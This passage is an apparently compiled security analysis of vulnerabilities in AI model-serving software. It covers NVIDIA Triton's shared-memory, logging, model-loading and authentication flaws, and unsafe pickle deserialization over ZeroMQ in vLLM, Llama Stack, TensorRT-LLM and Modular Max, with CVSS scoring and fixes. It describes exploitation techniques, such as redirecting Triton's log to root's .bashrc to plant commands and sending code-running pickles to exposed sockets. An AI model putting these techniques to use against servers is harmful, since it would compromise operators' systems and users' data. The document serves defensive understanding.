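The engineer then tried to turn the crash into remote code execution. They wrote a test program that sent many arrangements of chunks and, after each crash, recorded the state of the processor and the stack and restarted the server. A few results suggested some control over memory, but the engineer found no way to run code.

NVIDIA nevertheless confirmed the flaws as CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, with a score of 9.8 each. NVIDIA's August *Security Bulletin* (2025) lists remote code execution as a possible consequence of both.

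The CVSS formula shows how much that possibility adds. If an attacker can crash the server but cannot read or change anything, only availability counts towards the impact:

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

The exploitability part is still 3.89, because the attack needs no account and no help from a user. The sum is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. The other 2.3 points come from effects that Trail of Bits tried and failed to produce.

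Trail of Bits calls code execution a "realistic outcome" of its bugs and cites CVE-2025-23334 from Wiz's chain. This is weak support, because that flaw is in the Python backend and involves a different kind of mistake. It helps show that an attacker can take over Triton, but provides little evidence about whether they could do so by overflowing the HTTP server's stack.

A better argument for the high score is that a program that reserves far more stack than it has can skip past the protected area at the end and reach memory that belongs to something else. Attackers have used this kind of mistake to run code in other software, and one engineer's failed attempt is limited evidence that nobody could succeed. NVIDIA's caution is defensible, but the published evidence for both 9.8 scores shows only a crash.

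By contrast, the scores for the flaws in Wiz's chain understate the risk, because the flaws were parts of an attack that could take over the server. The Zero Day Initiative scored the leaking error message 7.5, and BeyondMachines gives the out-of-bounds read only 5.9. An operator who patched only flaws rated critical would have skipped both. This mattered less in practice because a single update fixed the whole chain along with the two flaws scored 9.8.

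### The August release

NVIDIA received Wiz's report on 15 May 2025, acknowledged it the next day, and released the fixes on 4 August, 81 days after the report. The fixed version was 25.07, as Triton numbers its versions by year and month. Wiz advised operators to update both the server and the Python backend to that version. It published its account on the same day as the fixes, so anyone could read how to obtain and register the private region before most operators had time to update. Wiz withheld the last step, which gave operators some protection.

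NVIDIA fixed the stack overflow by moving the list of pieces from the stack to the heap, a much larger pool of memory that a program can draw on as needed. If the request for memory fails, Triton now returns an error to the client instead of crashing. NVIDIA also added automated tests to catch the mistake if a developer reintroduces it. At least one of the two bugs had been in Triton for more than five years.

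According to BeyondMachines' list, six of the 17 fixes announced in August were in version 25.05, two in 25.06 and nine in 25.07. NVIDIA had therefore shipped almost half of the fixes before telling operators about the flaws. Shipping fixes first gives attackers less warning, but an operator who postponed those updates would not have known they were missing security fixes.

At least nine of the 17 flaws involved memory or size calculations, according to NVIDIA's descriptions. They include out-of-bounds reads and writes, integer overflows, and requests that made the server allocate too much memory. C++ leaves most checks for such errors to the programmer, and Triton's developers repeatedly trusted sizes and memory locations that a client could influence.

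Another of the August flaws, CVE-2025-23317, was in the HTTP server and scored 9.1. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, an attacker can send a crafted request that starts a reverse shell, in which the server opens a connection to the attacker and accepts commands through it. This gives the attacker control much more directly than Wiz's chain or the stack overflow does.

### Did version 25.07 fix the problem?

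On 16 September 2025 NVIDIA published another bulletin on Triton. A government advisory hosted by ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, lists five flaws from it, and two of these raise the question of whether the August fixes were complete:

- CVE-2025-23328 is an out-of-bounds write that an attacker can cause with crafted input.
- CVE-2025-23329 is memory corruption that an attacker can cause by finding and accessing the Python backend's shared memory region.

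Both flaws have a score of 7.5, and NVIDIA says an attacker could use either one to cause a denial of service, making the server unavailable.

CVE-2025-23329 seems very similar to the middle step of Wiz's chain. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025) lists every version before 25.08 as affected, including 25.07, which Wiz had recommended six weeks earlier. It classifies the flaw as improper access control, meaning the program let someone use a resource that should have been off limits.

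The three CVEs in Wiz's chain cover the leaked name of a shared-memory region, an out-of-bounds write and an out-of-bounds read. None of their descriptions mentions the missing check on who owns a region. A plausible explanation is that version 25.07 stopped the error message from revealing the name and fixed the out-of-bounds errors, but an attacker who learned the name another way could still open the region until version 25.08 prevented this.

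This is an inference from short descriptions. NVIDIA has not described the September flaw as a failure of the earlier fix, and the September edition of its *Security Bulletin* (2025) does not describe how an attacker would identify the region. The order of the CVE numbers does not help either, because NVIDIA reserved both CVE-2025-23319 and CVE-2025-23329 on 14 January 2025, months before Wiz's report. The August release probably left the private region partly exposed, but there is no evidence that Wiz's full chain still worked against it. A note that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to the record on 18 September reported no known exploitation.

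The case for linking CVE-2025-23328 to the August flaws is much weaker. Nothing in its description connects them, and "specially crafted input" could refer to almost any part of Triton.

A proposed change to Triton's shared memory code on GitHub (2025), open for review on 6 August, corrected a calculation that counted the starting position within a registered region twice. This kind of error makes a program access memory further along than it should. The change has no linked CVE number, so it may have been an ordinary bug fix.

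Researchers had also found flaws in Triton's shared memory feature before 2025. *Preauth RCE on NVIDIA Triton Server* reported CVE-2024-0088, in which Triton failed to check the parameters of a shared memory request and could write to an address an attacker chose. Tenable's *CVE-2024-0116* (2024) covers an out-of-bounds read that occurred if a user released a region while the server was still using it. Its severity score was only 4.9, partly because the attacker needed high privileges. In both cases Triton relied on client-supplied information about memory, so a further gap in the August fixes is less surprising.

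An operator could easily have missed the importance of the 25.08 update, because NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 25.08* lists one new feature, support for version 13 of its CUDA software, and does not mention security. The bulletins name Windows as affected, but the release notes in *github triton-inference-server/server v2.60.0* state that 25.08 has no Windows release and that the latest one is 25.01. That version predates every fix in the August and September bulletins, so a Windows operator would have had to build a newer version from source or move to Linux.

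### Later crashes and the 2026 bulletins

The code that receives HTTP requests continued to have flaws that could crash Triton. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz had found that malformed JSON, sent in chunks, could crash the server through several endpoints, including the one for inference. vuln.today's *Triton Inference Server* lists CVE-2025-33201, in which extra-large requests could crash it. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a crash in the function that converts a request's stored data into JSON. Without logging in, an attacker could make the function raise an error that no other part of the program handled, which stopped the server.

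The first Triton bulletins of 2026 were mostly about crashes too. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server (March 2026)* (2026) lists three flaws that could at worst cause denial of service. One was a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations on the same data overlap.

NVIDIA then disclosed five more flaws, which the UAE's Cyber Security Council reported to operators in *Multiple Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server and NVIDIA DALI* (2026) on 7 April. One of them, CVE-2026-24146, let a request make Triton reserve an uncontrolled amount of memory, the same general mistake that Trail of Bits had found on the stack. heise online's *AI Tools* reported that four of the five were rated "high" and that there was no sign of attacks. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server* (2026) rates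 all five "medium". A crash that a stranger can repeat at will is serious under either rating for a company whose product depends on Triton, but it does not expose the model or users' data.

The May 2026 bulletin was more serious. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server (May 2026)* (2026) lists eight flaws, led by CVE-2026-24207, which lets an attacker bypass Triton's authentication through a different path or channel. Action1's *CVE-2026-24206* gives the bypass a score of 9.8. The same update fixed an out-of-bounds read and an integer overflow, in which the result of a calculation is too large for the space that holds it, so memory errors were still appearing a year after Pwn2Own.

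The authentication bypass matters most to operators who had turned on Triton's optional login checks, because without those checks a stranger could already use the protected functions. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) lists code execution and information disclosure among the possible effects and says that all versions before 26.03 are affected. The version number suggests that the fix came out about two months before the public record of 20 May. As with the early fixes in 2025, operators who updated regularly were protected before the flaw was made public.

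NVIDIA released further fixes for Triton on Linux in August 2026, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026). Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47487* describes another 2026 flaw, in Triton's plugin for MLflow, a tool for managing models. A user could read or change files outside the model folder by putting a file path in a model's name.

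On 9 September 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) warned of more flaws, some affecting versions up to 26.03 and others up to 26.06. An operator who installed 25.07 to stop Wiz's chain and did not update Triton again would by then have missed more than a year of security fixes, including the one for the authentication bypass.

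## Triton's model-loading and logging endpoints

A client with permission to load models may be able to take over Triton without exploiting any bugs, because a Triton model can be a Python program, which Triton runs when it loads the model. Wiz needed a chain of bugs to get from a web request to a possible takeover.

### The model repository and its three modes

Triton loads models from a model repository, a folder with a subfolder for each model. Each subfolder contains a configuration file, config.pbtxt, and a folder for each version of the model.

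In "none" mode, the default, Triton tries to load every model in the repository when it starts. According to NVIDIA's *Model Management*, the server then ignores changes to the repository and returns an error for any request to load or unload a model. The operator has to restart the server to add or replace a model.

In "poll" mode, Triton periodically checks the model repository and loads whatever is new. NVIDIA advises against this in production because Triton might check the repository while someone is still copying files into it. That leaves "explicit" mode for operators who need to change models without a restart.

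In "explicit" mode, Triton starts with only the models that the operator names, and clients load and unload others by sending requests. This is useful for a company that has 40 models but only enough GPU memory for five. A client can send a new configuration with the load request and, according to the known issues listed in NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 26.03*, can also send the model's files, encoded as text. Someone who can reach this endpoint can therefore load a model that the operator never put in the repository.

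### Why permission to load is permission to run code

A model for the Python backend is a Python file. When Triton loads the model, the backend's stub process reads the file and calls its setup function, before the model receives any inference requests. If a client wrote the file, loading the model runs the client's code. Every component is working as NVIDIA intended, and the result is the same as with the handler in a TorchServe archive.

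NVIDIA says that code supplied with a model can use any files, credentials and network connections available to the process that runs it. Operators can remove the easiest way to run such code by building Triton without the Python backend. But a model's subfolder can also contain a compiled library that acts as the model's own backend, so a server built this way can still run code supplied with a model.

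Write access to the repository is nearly as powerful as access to the load endpoint. If an attacker copies a Python model into the repository, it runs at the server's next check in "poll" mode, or at its next restart in "none" mode. So NVIDIA tells operators to restrict who can write to the repository and to the separate folder that holds the backends.

### Flaws in the load request

CVE-2023-31036 let a client access paths outside the folder that Triton was supposed to stay in. NVD's *CVE-2023-31036 Detail* describes it as a relative path traversal through the load API, which uses the same ".." trick that got past TorchServe's list of permitted addresses. It works only if the operator has started Triton in "explicit" mode. The path was probably in the name of a file that the client sent with the load request, though this is a guess. Wiz's *CVE-2023-31036* lists every version before 2.40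 as affected, and NVIDIA's release table matches 2.40 to the November 2023 release, 23.11.

NVD lists code execution among the flaw's possible effects. A client who could already load a Python model would have gained very little from that. The flaw would have mattered more on a server without the Python backend, where an attacker might have used it to change a file elsewhere on the machine and then waited for another program to run that file.

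In September 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a more direct flaw in the same group of endpoints. According to *CVE-2025-23316* (2025), from Croatia's national computer emergency team, CERT.hr, the flaw was in the Python backend and let an attacker run code remotely by manipulating the model name in a request to the model control APIs. GCVE classifies it as command injection, in which a program builds an operating-system command from user-supplied text. NVIDIA fixed it in version 25.08.

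This flaw could have let a client run code even where an operator had closed the documented route. Suppose a gateway in front of Triton let clients choose a model from the repository but removed any files or configuration they tried to add. A command hidden in the model's name could still have got through. Without such a gateway, this flaw, too, may have added little, since a client who could name a model could often supply one.

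Triton had further problems with how it handled names and paths. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24147* describes a path traversal in versions before 26.02 that let an attacker upload a model configuration and obtain information from the server. Version 26.03 added a check on model names in management requests and fixed path traversals in two other places, including the code that deploys models from MLflow. Three months later, NVIDIA tightened the handling of file paths again in *Triton Inference Server Release 26.06*.

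### The logging endpoint

Triton lets a client change the server's logging settings while it runs, so an engineer can get more detailed logs of a fault without a restart. NVIDIA's *Logging Extension* lists the settings, which include the level of detail and `log_file`, the file where Triton saves its logs. Before version 24.04, a client could set `log_file` to any path on the machine.

MITRE's entry for this vulnerability, *CVE-2024-0087* (2024), lists versions 22.09 to 24.03 as affected, about a year and a half of releases, and explains that Triton appends its logs to the file if the file already exists. An attacker could therefore add to a file this way but not replace its contents. The attacker also had some control over the added text, because logs quote parts of client requests.

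The flaw affected servers in every model-control mode. NVIDIA's prebuilt server enables the logging endpoint by default, so operators who had left model loading off, as NVIDIA recommends, were still exposed.

### What Peng and Lawliet demonstrated

Zhiniang Peng and a colleague who uses the name Lawliet reported the flaw to NVIDIA and published a demonstration in *Preauth RCE on NVIDIA Triton Server*. "Preauth RCE" means remote code execution without a login.

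Peng and Lawliet pointed Triton's log at the root user's .bashrc, a script that runs whenever root opens a shell, and made the logging more detailed. They then sent a request with a command in its URL, and Triton appended the request, including the command, to the script. The shell can't interpret most of a log entry, but it still runs a command embedded in one. When they ran the script, the command's output appeared in a new file.

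Peng and Lawliet ran the script themselves, which they describe as a simulation. They showed that a stranger could plant a command in a file they chose, and that the command would work once something ran the file. A real attacker would have had to wait for that to happen. The wait might be a few hours on a machine where engineers log in every day, but nobody may ever open a command line as root inside a container that runs only Triton. The attacker could have picked a different script, and Peng and Lawliet suggest those belonging to the application around the model. The day after the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack.

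The demonstration also relied on Triton having permission to change root's files. NVIDIA's containers include an account without administrator rights, triton-server, but the operator has to select it. Running Triton under that account would have protected root's .bashrc, but not scripts the account could modify.

Peng and Lawliet demonstrated only a crash for their other finding, the memory flaw CVE-2024-0088. A client that uses shared memory specifies how far into the shared region Triton should write a model's output. They set this offset to 2⁶⁴ − 32, which a 64-bit program can read as −32, and a debugger confirmed that Triton had tried to write exactly 32 bytes before the start of the region. This is good evidence that an attacker could control where Triton writes, but Peng and Lawliet did not use the flaw to run code. They also did not test the self-driving cars and AI assistants that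 they describe as possible victims.

In the crash test, Peng and Lawliet registered triton_python_backend_shm_region_2, the Python backend's own private memory. They did not need to leak its name, because at the time the name ended in a simple number. NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 24.04* introduced long random names, with the stated purpose of letting several servers run on one machine without a clash. Wiz got around those names by using an error message that leaked them. NVIDIA had therefore received a working example of a client opening the private region about a year before Wiz reported the same step. If version 25.08 finally stopped it, as seems likely, the gap stayed open for some 16 months after 24.04.

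NVIDIA fixed the logging flaw in release 24.04 by no longer letting clients change where Triton writes its log. The release also stopped clients from changing where Triton writes trace files, which record how long each stage of a request takes, so NVIDIA's engineers had probably noticed that clients could misuse that setting too.

### Who counts as having privileges?

Triton has no user accounts. Its built-in login is an optional shared secret, and unless the operator sets one, anyone who can connect can use any enabled endpoint. The severity scores for these flaws still differ on the privileges an attacker needs. NVIDIA's score for the logging flaw, in MITRE's record, is based on high privileges, roughly those of an administrator. vuln.today's *Triton Inference Server CVE-2024-0087* (2024) gives a score from NVD that is based on low privileges. For the path traversal, Wiz and OSV's *CVE-2023-31036*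 (2024) both rate the required privileges as low and differ only on how hard the attack is.

The last column shows what each score becomes under the CVSS formula if the answer to that one question is "none":

| Flaw | Source of score | Privileges assumed | Published score | Score with "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, CVE-2023-31036 | Wiz | Low | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Path traversal, CVE-2023-31036 | OSV | Low | 8.8 | 9.8 |
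| Log file, CVE-2024-0087 | MITRE | High | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Log file, CVE-2024-0087 | vuln.today | Low | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| Model name, CVE-2025-23316 | CERT.hr | None | 9.8 | 9.8 |

"High" is correct if Triton is deployed as NVIDIA expects, with only administrators able to reach the logging endpoint, but "None" is correct for the default configuration and matches what Peng and Lawliet did.

### Code execution by design

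The scores reflect a wider disagreement about who is at fault when a stranger uses a powerful function. NVIDIA makes the developer who builds and deploys a Triton system responsible for its security, and says that only trusted people should have access to the load endpoints. On this view, an operator who exposes them has made a mistake, and Triton has no flaw to fix. Oligo took the opposite view of TorchServe's open management API and blamed the default settings. Researchers who share Oligo's view want functions that can run code to be off or require a login by default.

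NVIDIA has the stronger argument on model loading. Triton already meets the demand that loading be off by default, since an operator must choose "explicit" mode to enable it. By April 2024, NVIDIA was warning that choosing this mode can lead to arbitrary code execution. TorchServe's users had no such warning.

Triton's "explicit" mode doesn't include a login. The operator has to add one separately for HTTP and gRPC, using a different option for each, because Triton accepts both by default. Protecting only HTTP leaves gRPC open, the same kind of gap that Kroll found in TorchServe. NVIDIA's quick-start example for version 26.04 starts Triton in "explicit" mode without a shared secret and connects the container directly to the host machine's network, and many people will copy that command before they read a security guide.

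It is much harder to blame operators for the logging endpoint. It was on by default and required no login, and few people would expect a logging setting to let a stranger run commands. NVIDIA's general advice to put Triton behind a gateway would have stopped the attack if the gateway blocked that endpoint. But when NVIDIA learned of the problem, it stopped clients from changing the setting at all, in line with the researchers' principle.

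NVIDIA has also made the operator's mistake in one of its own products, Riva, which provides speech recognition and synthetic voices and runs Triton internally. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Riva Triton Inference Server Missing Authentication Vulnerability* (2025) reports that Riva's configuration left the Triton API open to anyone on the network without a login. NVIDIA treated this as a vulnerability and released an update. If NVIDIA can ship a product that doesn't follow its own deployment guide, other companies will do the same, and a safer default would protect them.

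### How well the login works

Requiring a login protects a function only if every route to that function enforces the requirement. Triton accepts the same kinds of request through several front ends, including ones for Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI. Version 26.03 applied the HTTP restrictions to both, which implies that earlier versions had not fully done so. It is also the first version without the alternate-path authentication bypass that MITRE lists as CVE-2026-24207.

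The two are probably the same problem. ProjectDiscovery, which makes a vulnerability scanner, published a test for the bypass in *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server <= 26.02* (2026). The test requests a list of models from an address that the SageMaker front end uses and checks whether the server refuses because the API is restricted. A server whose operator never set a secret would also test positive, so counting positives would overstate how many servers have the bypass. The SageMaker front end is off by default, which should limit how many servers are affected.

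NVIDIA was still fixing gaps in July 2026, when *Triton Inference Server Release 26.07* added the check to the SageMaker function that sends a request to a chosen model. The release also stopped the OpenAI-compatible front end from printing the secret in its startup log, where anyone with log access could have read it.

Switching a function off avoids these problems because there is no login to bypass. NVIDIA did this with the shared memory feature that both Peng and Wiz had abused. Since *Triton Inference Server Release 26.04*, clients cannot use shared memory unless the operator starts the server with an option that allows it. The change broke setups that relied on the feature, so their operators had to add the option.

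## Unsafe pickle messages over ZeroMQ, from Llama Stack to vLLM and TensorRT-LLM

In 2024 and 2025 Oligo Security, the company behind the ShellTorch research, reported the same mistake to the developers of several inference servers. The servers sent messages between processes through ZeroMQ and decoded them with pickle, without checking who had sent them. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and argued that it had spread because developers copied each other's code.

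### How pickle runs code

A pickle is a set of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. For example, the pickle of the complex number 3 + 4i contains the name of Python's built-in `complex` function and the arguments 3 and 4. To decode it, Python looks up the function, calls it with the arguments and keeps the result. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, an object can specify any function or class for this purpose.

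The function doesn't have to build an object. If someone replaces `complex` with `print` and the two numbers with "hello", a program that decodes the bytes will print "hello". The example in the Python documentation calls the function that runs operating-system commands and gives it a command that displays "hello world", which an attacker would only have to change.

Pickle stores a function's name, not its code, so the function must already exist on the receiving machine. This hardly limits an attacker, because every Python installation includes functions that can start other programs.

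Python runs the function while decoding the message, so checking afterward whether the message is a valid inference request can't prevent the function from running.

Developers use pickle because it can handle almost any Python object, whereas JSON would require them to write conversion code for many of those objects.

### A convenience function

ZeroMQ itself only moves bytes. PyZMQ, the library that Python programs use to work with it, adds a few convenience functions for sending and receiving objects. One of them, `recv_pyobj()`, has a body of two lines, which Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* reproduces:

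```
msg = self.recv(flags)
return self._deserialize(msg, pickle.loads)
```

The first line takes a message from the socket and the second unpickles it. The name `recv_pyobj()` doesn't contain the word "pickle", and it resembles `recv_json()`, which is far safer. PyZMQ's maintainers meant both methods for convenience and for people learning the library. After Oligo's first report, they added a warning that calling `recv_pyobj()` means trusting incoming messages with "full arbitrary code execution".

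A PyZMQ maintainer told Oligo that running `recv_pyobj()` on an open socket was the application's choice, not the library's. That is true, but before the warning, programmers had to know how the function worked to realise they were making that choice.

### Llama Stack

Llama Stack is Meta's framework for building applications with its Llama models. Its default inference code opened a second TCP port for its own processes to communicate, and read messages from that port with `recv_pyobj()`. Llama Stack can also pass inference to another product, such as vLLM or Amazon's Bedrock, and the flaw did not affect those setups.

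Oligo's demonstration looked for open ZeroMQ ports on the same machine and sent a pickle that created a file when Llama Stack decoded it. This proves that a message could run a command, but not that an outsider could reach the port. Oligo's summary describes an attack "from the network", though Oligo explains that this requires the socket to be exposed.

Meta scored the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, at 6.3, while the security company Snyk scored it at 9.8. They probably disagreed about who could reach the socket, because a successful attack does total harm either way.

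Meta fixed the flaw in version 0.0.41 on 10 October 2024, 11 days after Oligo reported it. The official record, reproduced by GCVE (2024), followed about two weeks later. CISA added a note to the record the next day, reporting no known exploitation.

### Seven pickle flaws in vLLM

vLLM had at least seven published flaws of this kind, and not all of them involved ZeroMQ. Three were in versions from 2024. NVD's *CVE-2024-9053 Detail* describes a server inside vLLM 0.6.0 that accepted commands for the engine and decoded them with cloudpickle, an extended version of pickle. GitLab's *CVE-2024-9052* (2025) covers a function in the same version that exchanged objects between distributed processes. OSV's *CVE-2024-11041* (2025) covers a third, in the message queue of version 0.6.2, with a score of 9.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-11041* offered no workaround that met the company's standards.

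The next two vulnerabilities were in vLLM's integration with Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches between machines in disaggregated serving. The sockets for these transfers had to be reachable from other machines. But Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration*, a copy of the project's first advisory, explains that the integration listened on all interfaces and operators could not limit it to a private network. They needed a firewall to block connections from untrusted machines.

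That first flaw was CVE-2025-29783. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-29783*, the developers fixed it in version 0.8.0 by replacing pickle with safetensors, a format that stores only arrays of numbers. They missed a second place in the Mooncake code that still called `recv_pyobj()`. This became CVE-2025-32444, which Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* lists with a score of 10.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) gives it 9.8 and lists every version from 0.6.5 until the fix in 0.8.5 as affected. The pickled message held only a memory address and a length, so the fix sends them as two plain numbers.

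CVE-2025-47277 also involved KV cache transfers, but in PyNcclPipe, a component that used PyTorch's networking instead of ZeroMQ. vLLM's developers intended the `--kv-ip` option, which set the address for these transfers, to keep the traffic on a private network. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026), PyTorch used that address only when connecting to another machine and still listened on all interfaces by default. An operator who followed vLLM's instructions could therefore still expose the port. Three parties reported the flaw independently, including Tencent's Zhuque Lab and vLLM developer Russell Bryant.

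Since version 0.8.5, vLLM has overridden PyTorch's default and forced the socket to use the address the operator chose. The advisory does not mention any change to the use of pickle.

### CVE-2025-30165 and the direction of the connection

The vLLM flaw that Oligo includes in ShadowMQ, CVE-2025-30165, is much harder to exploit than the Mooncake flaws. It affects deployments that split one model across several machines using tensor parallelism, in which each machine holds part of every layer. The primary machine sends work to the others, called secondaries.

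OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, describes a primary machine that opens a publishing socket and secondary machines that connect to it and unpickle whatever it publishes. The secondaries are therefore the vulnerable machines. A stranger on the internet cannot connect to a secondary's socket and send it a pickle, because that socket makes an outgoing connection and does not accept incoming ones.

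An attacker has two ways around this. The first is to take over the primary by some other means, after which every secondary will unpickle what the attacker sends. The developers therefore call the flaw an "escalation point". The second is to redirect a secondary's traffic. For example, an attacker on the same local network can use ARP cache poisoning to make the secondary connect to the attacker's machine instead of the primary and receive pickles from it.

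The advisory's score of 8.0 reflects these limits, since it is based on an attacker who is on a neighbouring network and has a basic account. Without those limits, the same harm would score 9.8 under the CVSS formula. CVE-2024-11041 has that score and appears to concern the same line of code, because vLLM's message queue carries these broadcasts. Whoever scored it seems to have assumed that an attacker could send messages to the queue from any network without an account.

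The primary's publishing socket listened on all interfaces. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202*, an outsider could connect to it and read the inference requests passing through, which included users' prompts. The outsider could not use this socket to send pickles to the secondaries.

NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* states that vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix this flaw in the old engine, V0. They left V0 alone partly because a fix would have changed too much code, and partly because a new engine, V1, had already become the default in version 0.8.0, before they published the advisory in May 2025. They advised anyone still using V0 across several machines to put those machines on a secure network. The flaw's score of 8.0 is "high", but Oligo lists it as critical and describes the replacement of V0 with V1 as a fix.

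OSV's entry nevertheless lists version 0.10.0 as fixed. The developers may have removed the affected code by then, but the entry still includes their decision not to fix the vulnerability.

### TensorRT-LLM, Modular Max and Sarathi-Serve

NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM had a similar flaw in its Python executor, the component that passes requests to the processes running the model. According to NVIDIA, exploiting the flaw, CVE-2025-23254, requires "local access" to the server (reproduced in GCVE, 2025). NVIDIA scored it 8.8, assuming the attacker already has an account on the machine (OpenCVE, *CVE-2025-23254*, 2025). NVIDIA announced the fix, version 0.18.2, on 29 April 2025.

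Oligo reports a score of 9.3 and attributes it to NVD. The CVSS formula also gives 9.3 if we assume the attacker needs no account and keep NVIDIA's other inputs. Even the higher score is therefore compatible with an attack that must start on the machine itself.

Modular Max is a model server from Modular. According to OSV's *GHSA-7xcv-9j6c-2fmc* (2025), its flaw, CVE-2025-60455, affects only servers whose operator had turned on an experimental feature for managing the KV cache. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025) rates its severity at 8.4, again assuming a local attacker. Oligo recorded videos of commands running on both TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max, so the flaws were almost certainly real, but sources disagree about whether an attacker would need local access.

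The table compares the receiving end of each connection:

| Flaw | What unpickled the message | Who could send one | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack, CVE-2024-50050 | A port for its own processes | A program on the machine, or a stranger if the port was exposed | 6.3 or 9.8 |
| vLLM with Mooncake, CVE-2025-32444 | A socket on all interfaces | Anyone who could reach the machine | 9.8 or 10.0 |
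| vLLM with PyNcclPipe, CVE-2025-47277 | A PyTorch service on all interfaces | Anyone who could reach the machine | 9.8 |
| vLLM on several machines, CVE-2025-30165 | A secondary's outgoing connection | Whoever controlled the primary or could redirect its traffic | 8.0 |
| TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | The Python executor | A user of the machine, according to NVIDIA | 8.8 |
| Modular Max, CVE-2025-60455 | An experimental KV cache feature | A program on the machine | 8.4 |

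Oligo also reported that Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft, was still vulnerable. Oligo's account gives no CVE number for the flaw, so an operator who relies on a vulnerability scanner might never learn of it. Probably few companies run a research framework in production, but researchers' GPU machines are also valuable to attackers.

### Did the flaw spread by copying?

Oligo's best evidence of copied code comes from SGLang. SGLang's developers began one vulnerable file with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo found the same unsafe decoding in it as in vLLM's CVE-2025-30165. Oligo considered the developers' fixes incomplete, and researchers reported further flaws in SGLang's sockets in 2026.

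Oligo states that the developers of Modular Max borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang. This may well be correct, but Oligo doesn't show the matching code or a comment like the one in SGLang's code.

For Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM, Oligo shows only that the code looks alike. It describes "nearly identical unsafe patterns", and in Llama Stack the pattern is a single call to a library function. Programmers who need to send Python objects through ZeroMQ can easily choose `recv_pyobj()` independently, since PyZMQ offered it for that purpose. Oligo blames documentation that rarely included warnings about such functions, and suggests that ChatGPT and similar tools repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. Both could plausibly explain the resemblance without one project having copied another.

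vLLM's own history also counts against copying as the main cause. Its developers used pickle with ZeroMQ, cloudpickle in a command server, and pickle again over PyTorch's networking. These were separate pieces of code with the same flaw. Most likely, programmers across the field reached for the handiest way to send an object on a network they assumed was private, and copying then carried some of the results to other projects.

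A search for copies of vLLM's files would find flaws that spread by copying, but finding mistakes that developers made independently requires searching for the unsafe calls themselves.

### What each fix leaves open

Meta replaced pickle with JSON in Llama Stack and used Pydantic, a library that checks whether incoming data has the expected fields and types. A JSON message can't make the decoder call a function, so decoding one does not run a sender's command. But the change did not by itself add authentication, so someone who reached the socket could still send a well-formed request that the server could not distinguish from a genuine one.

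Modular's developers chose msgpack, a more compact binary format that holds much the same kinds of data as JSON. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-60455* lists the three changes that make up the fix, which was released in version 25.6. Like JSON, msgpack removes pickle's code execution risk but does not identify the sender.

vLLM's V1 engine also uses msgpack, with an exception. In vLLM's *serial_utils*, the code that decodes these messages, two message types are reserved for pickle and cloudpickle. The decoder rejects both unless the operator sets `VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION`. The setting was still there in a newer version of vLLM's *serial_utils* from 2026. It is presumably for operators who need to send objects that a plain format can't describe. Oligo's description of V1 as safe is fair for the default, and the setting's name makes its danger clear, which is more than one could say of `recv_pyobj()`.

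NVIDIA kept pickle in TensorRT-LLM and added HMAC message authentication. The sender uses a secret key shared with the receiver to compute a short code from each message. The receiver recomputes the code and unpickles the message only if the two codes match. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid code, so HMAC stops attacks that JSON would still allow, such as forged but well-formed requests.

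HMAC gives no protection against someone who has the key. Every process that sends messages needs the key, so an attacker who takes over one process can probably use it to run code in the others. HMAC also doesn't hide the contents of messages. For programs that have to use pickle, PyZMQ's documentation recommends either HMAC or CURVE, ZeroMQ's own encryption and authentication. Its sample code for HMAC has typos and won't run as printed.

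Such a check also has to cover every connection. In May 2026 NVIDIA disclosed two more unsafe deserialization flaws in TensorRT-LLM, each scored 7.5 and both outside the Python executor it had repaired in 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) places one in the MPI server and lists versions before 1.2 as affected. MPI is a standard way of coordinating programs across machines. CVELogic's *nvidia tensorrt_llm CVE Vulnerabilities (4)* places the other, CVE-2026-24163, in a component for testing remote calls.

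Python's documentation describes another partial defence, giving the decoder a list of functions and classes that a pickle may name. This would block the "hello world" example. But the list has to be short and specific, since permitting a whole module also permits its most dangerous function.

The PyNcclPipe fix is the narrowest. It controls which network the socket listens on, but anyone on that network can still send a pickle. vLLM's *Security Guide* warns that all traffic between machines is "insecure by default" and says operators must isolate the network. That protection fails if an attacker gets onto the network, which might take only a stolen employee password or a flaw in an unrelated server.

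Replacing pickle with a safer format and adding authentication would have covered most of these gaps. Authentication would keep anyone without the key from sending requests, and the new format would protect the other machines if an attacker stole the key.

### Thousands of exposed sockets

Oligo reports finding thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of them "clearly belonging to production inference servers". It searched for the greeting that ZeroMQ programs exchange when they connect, before they send any messages.

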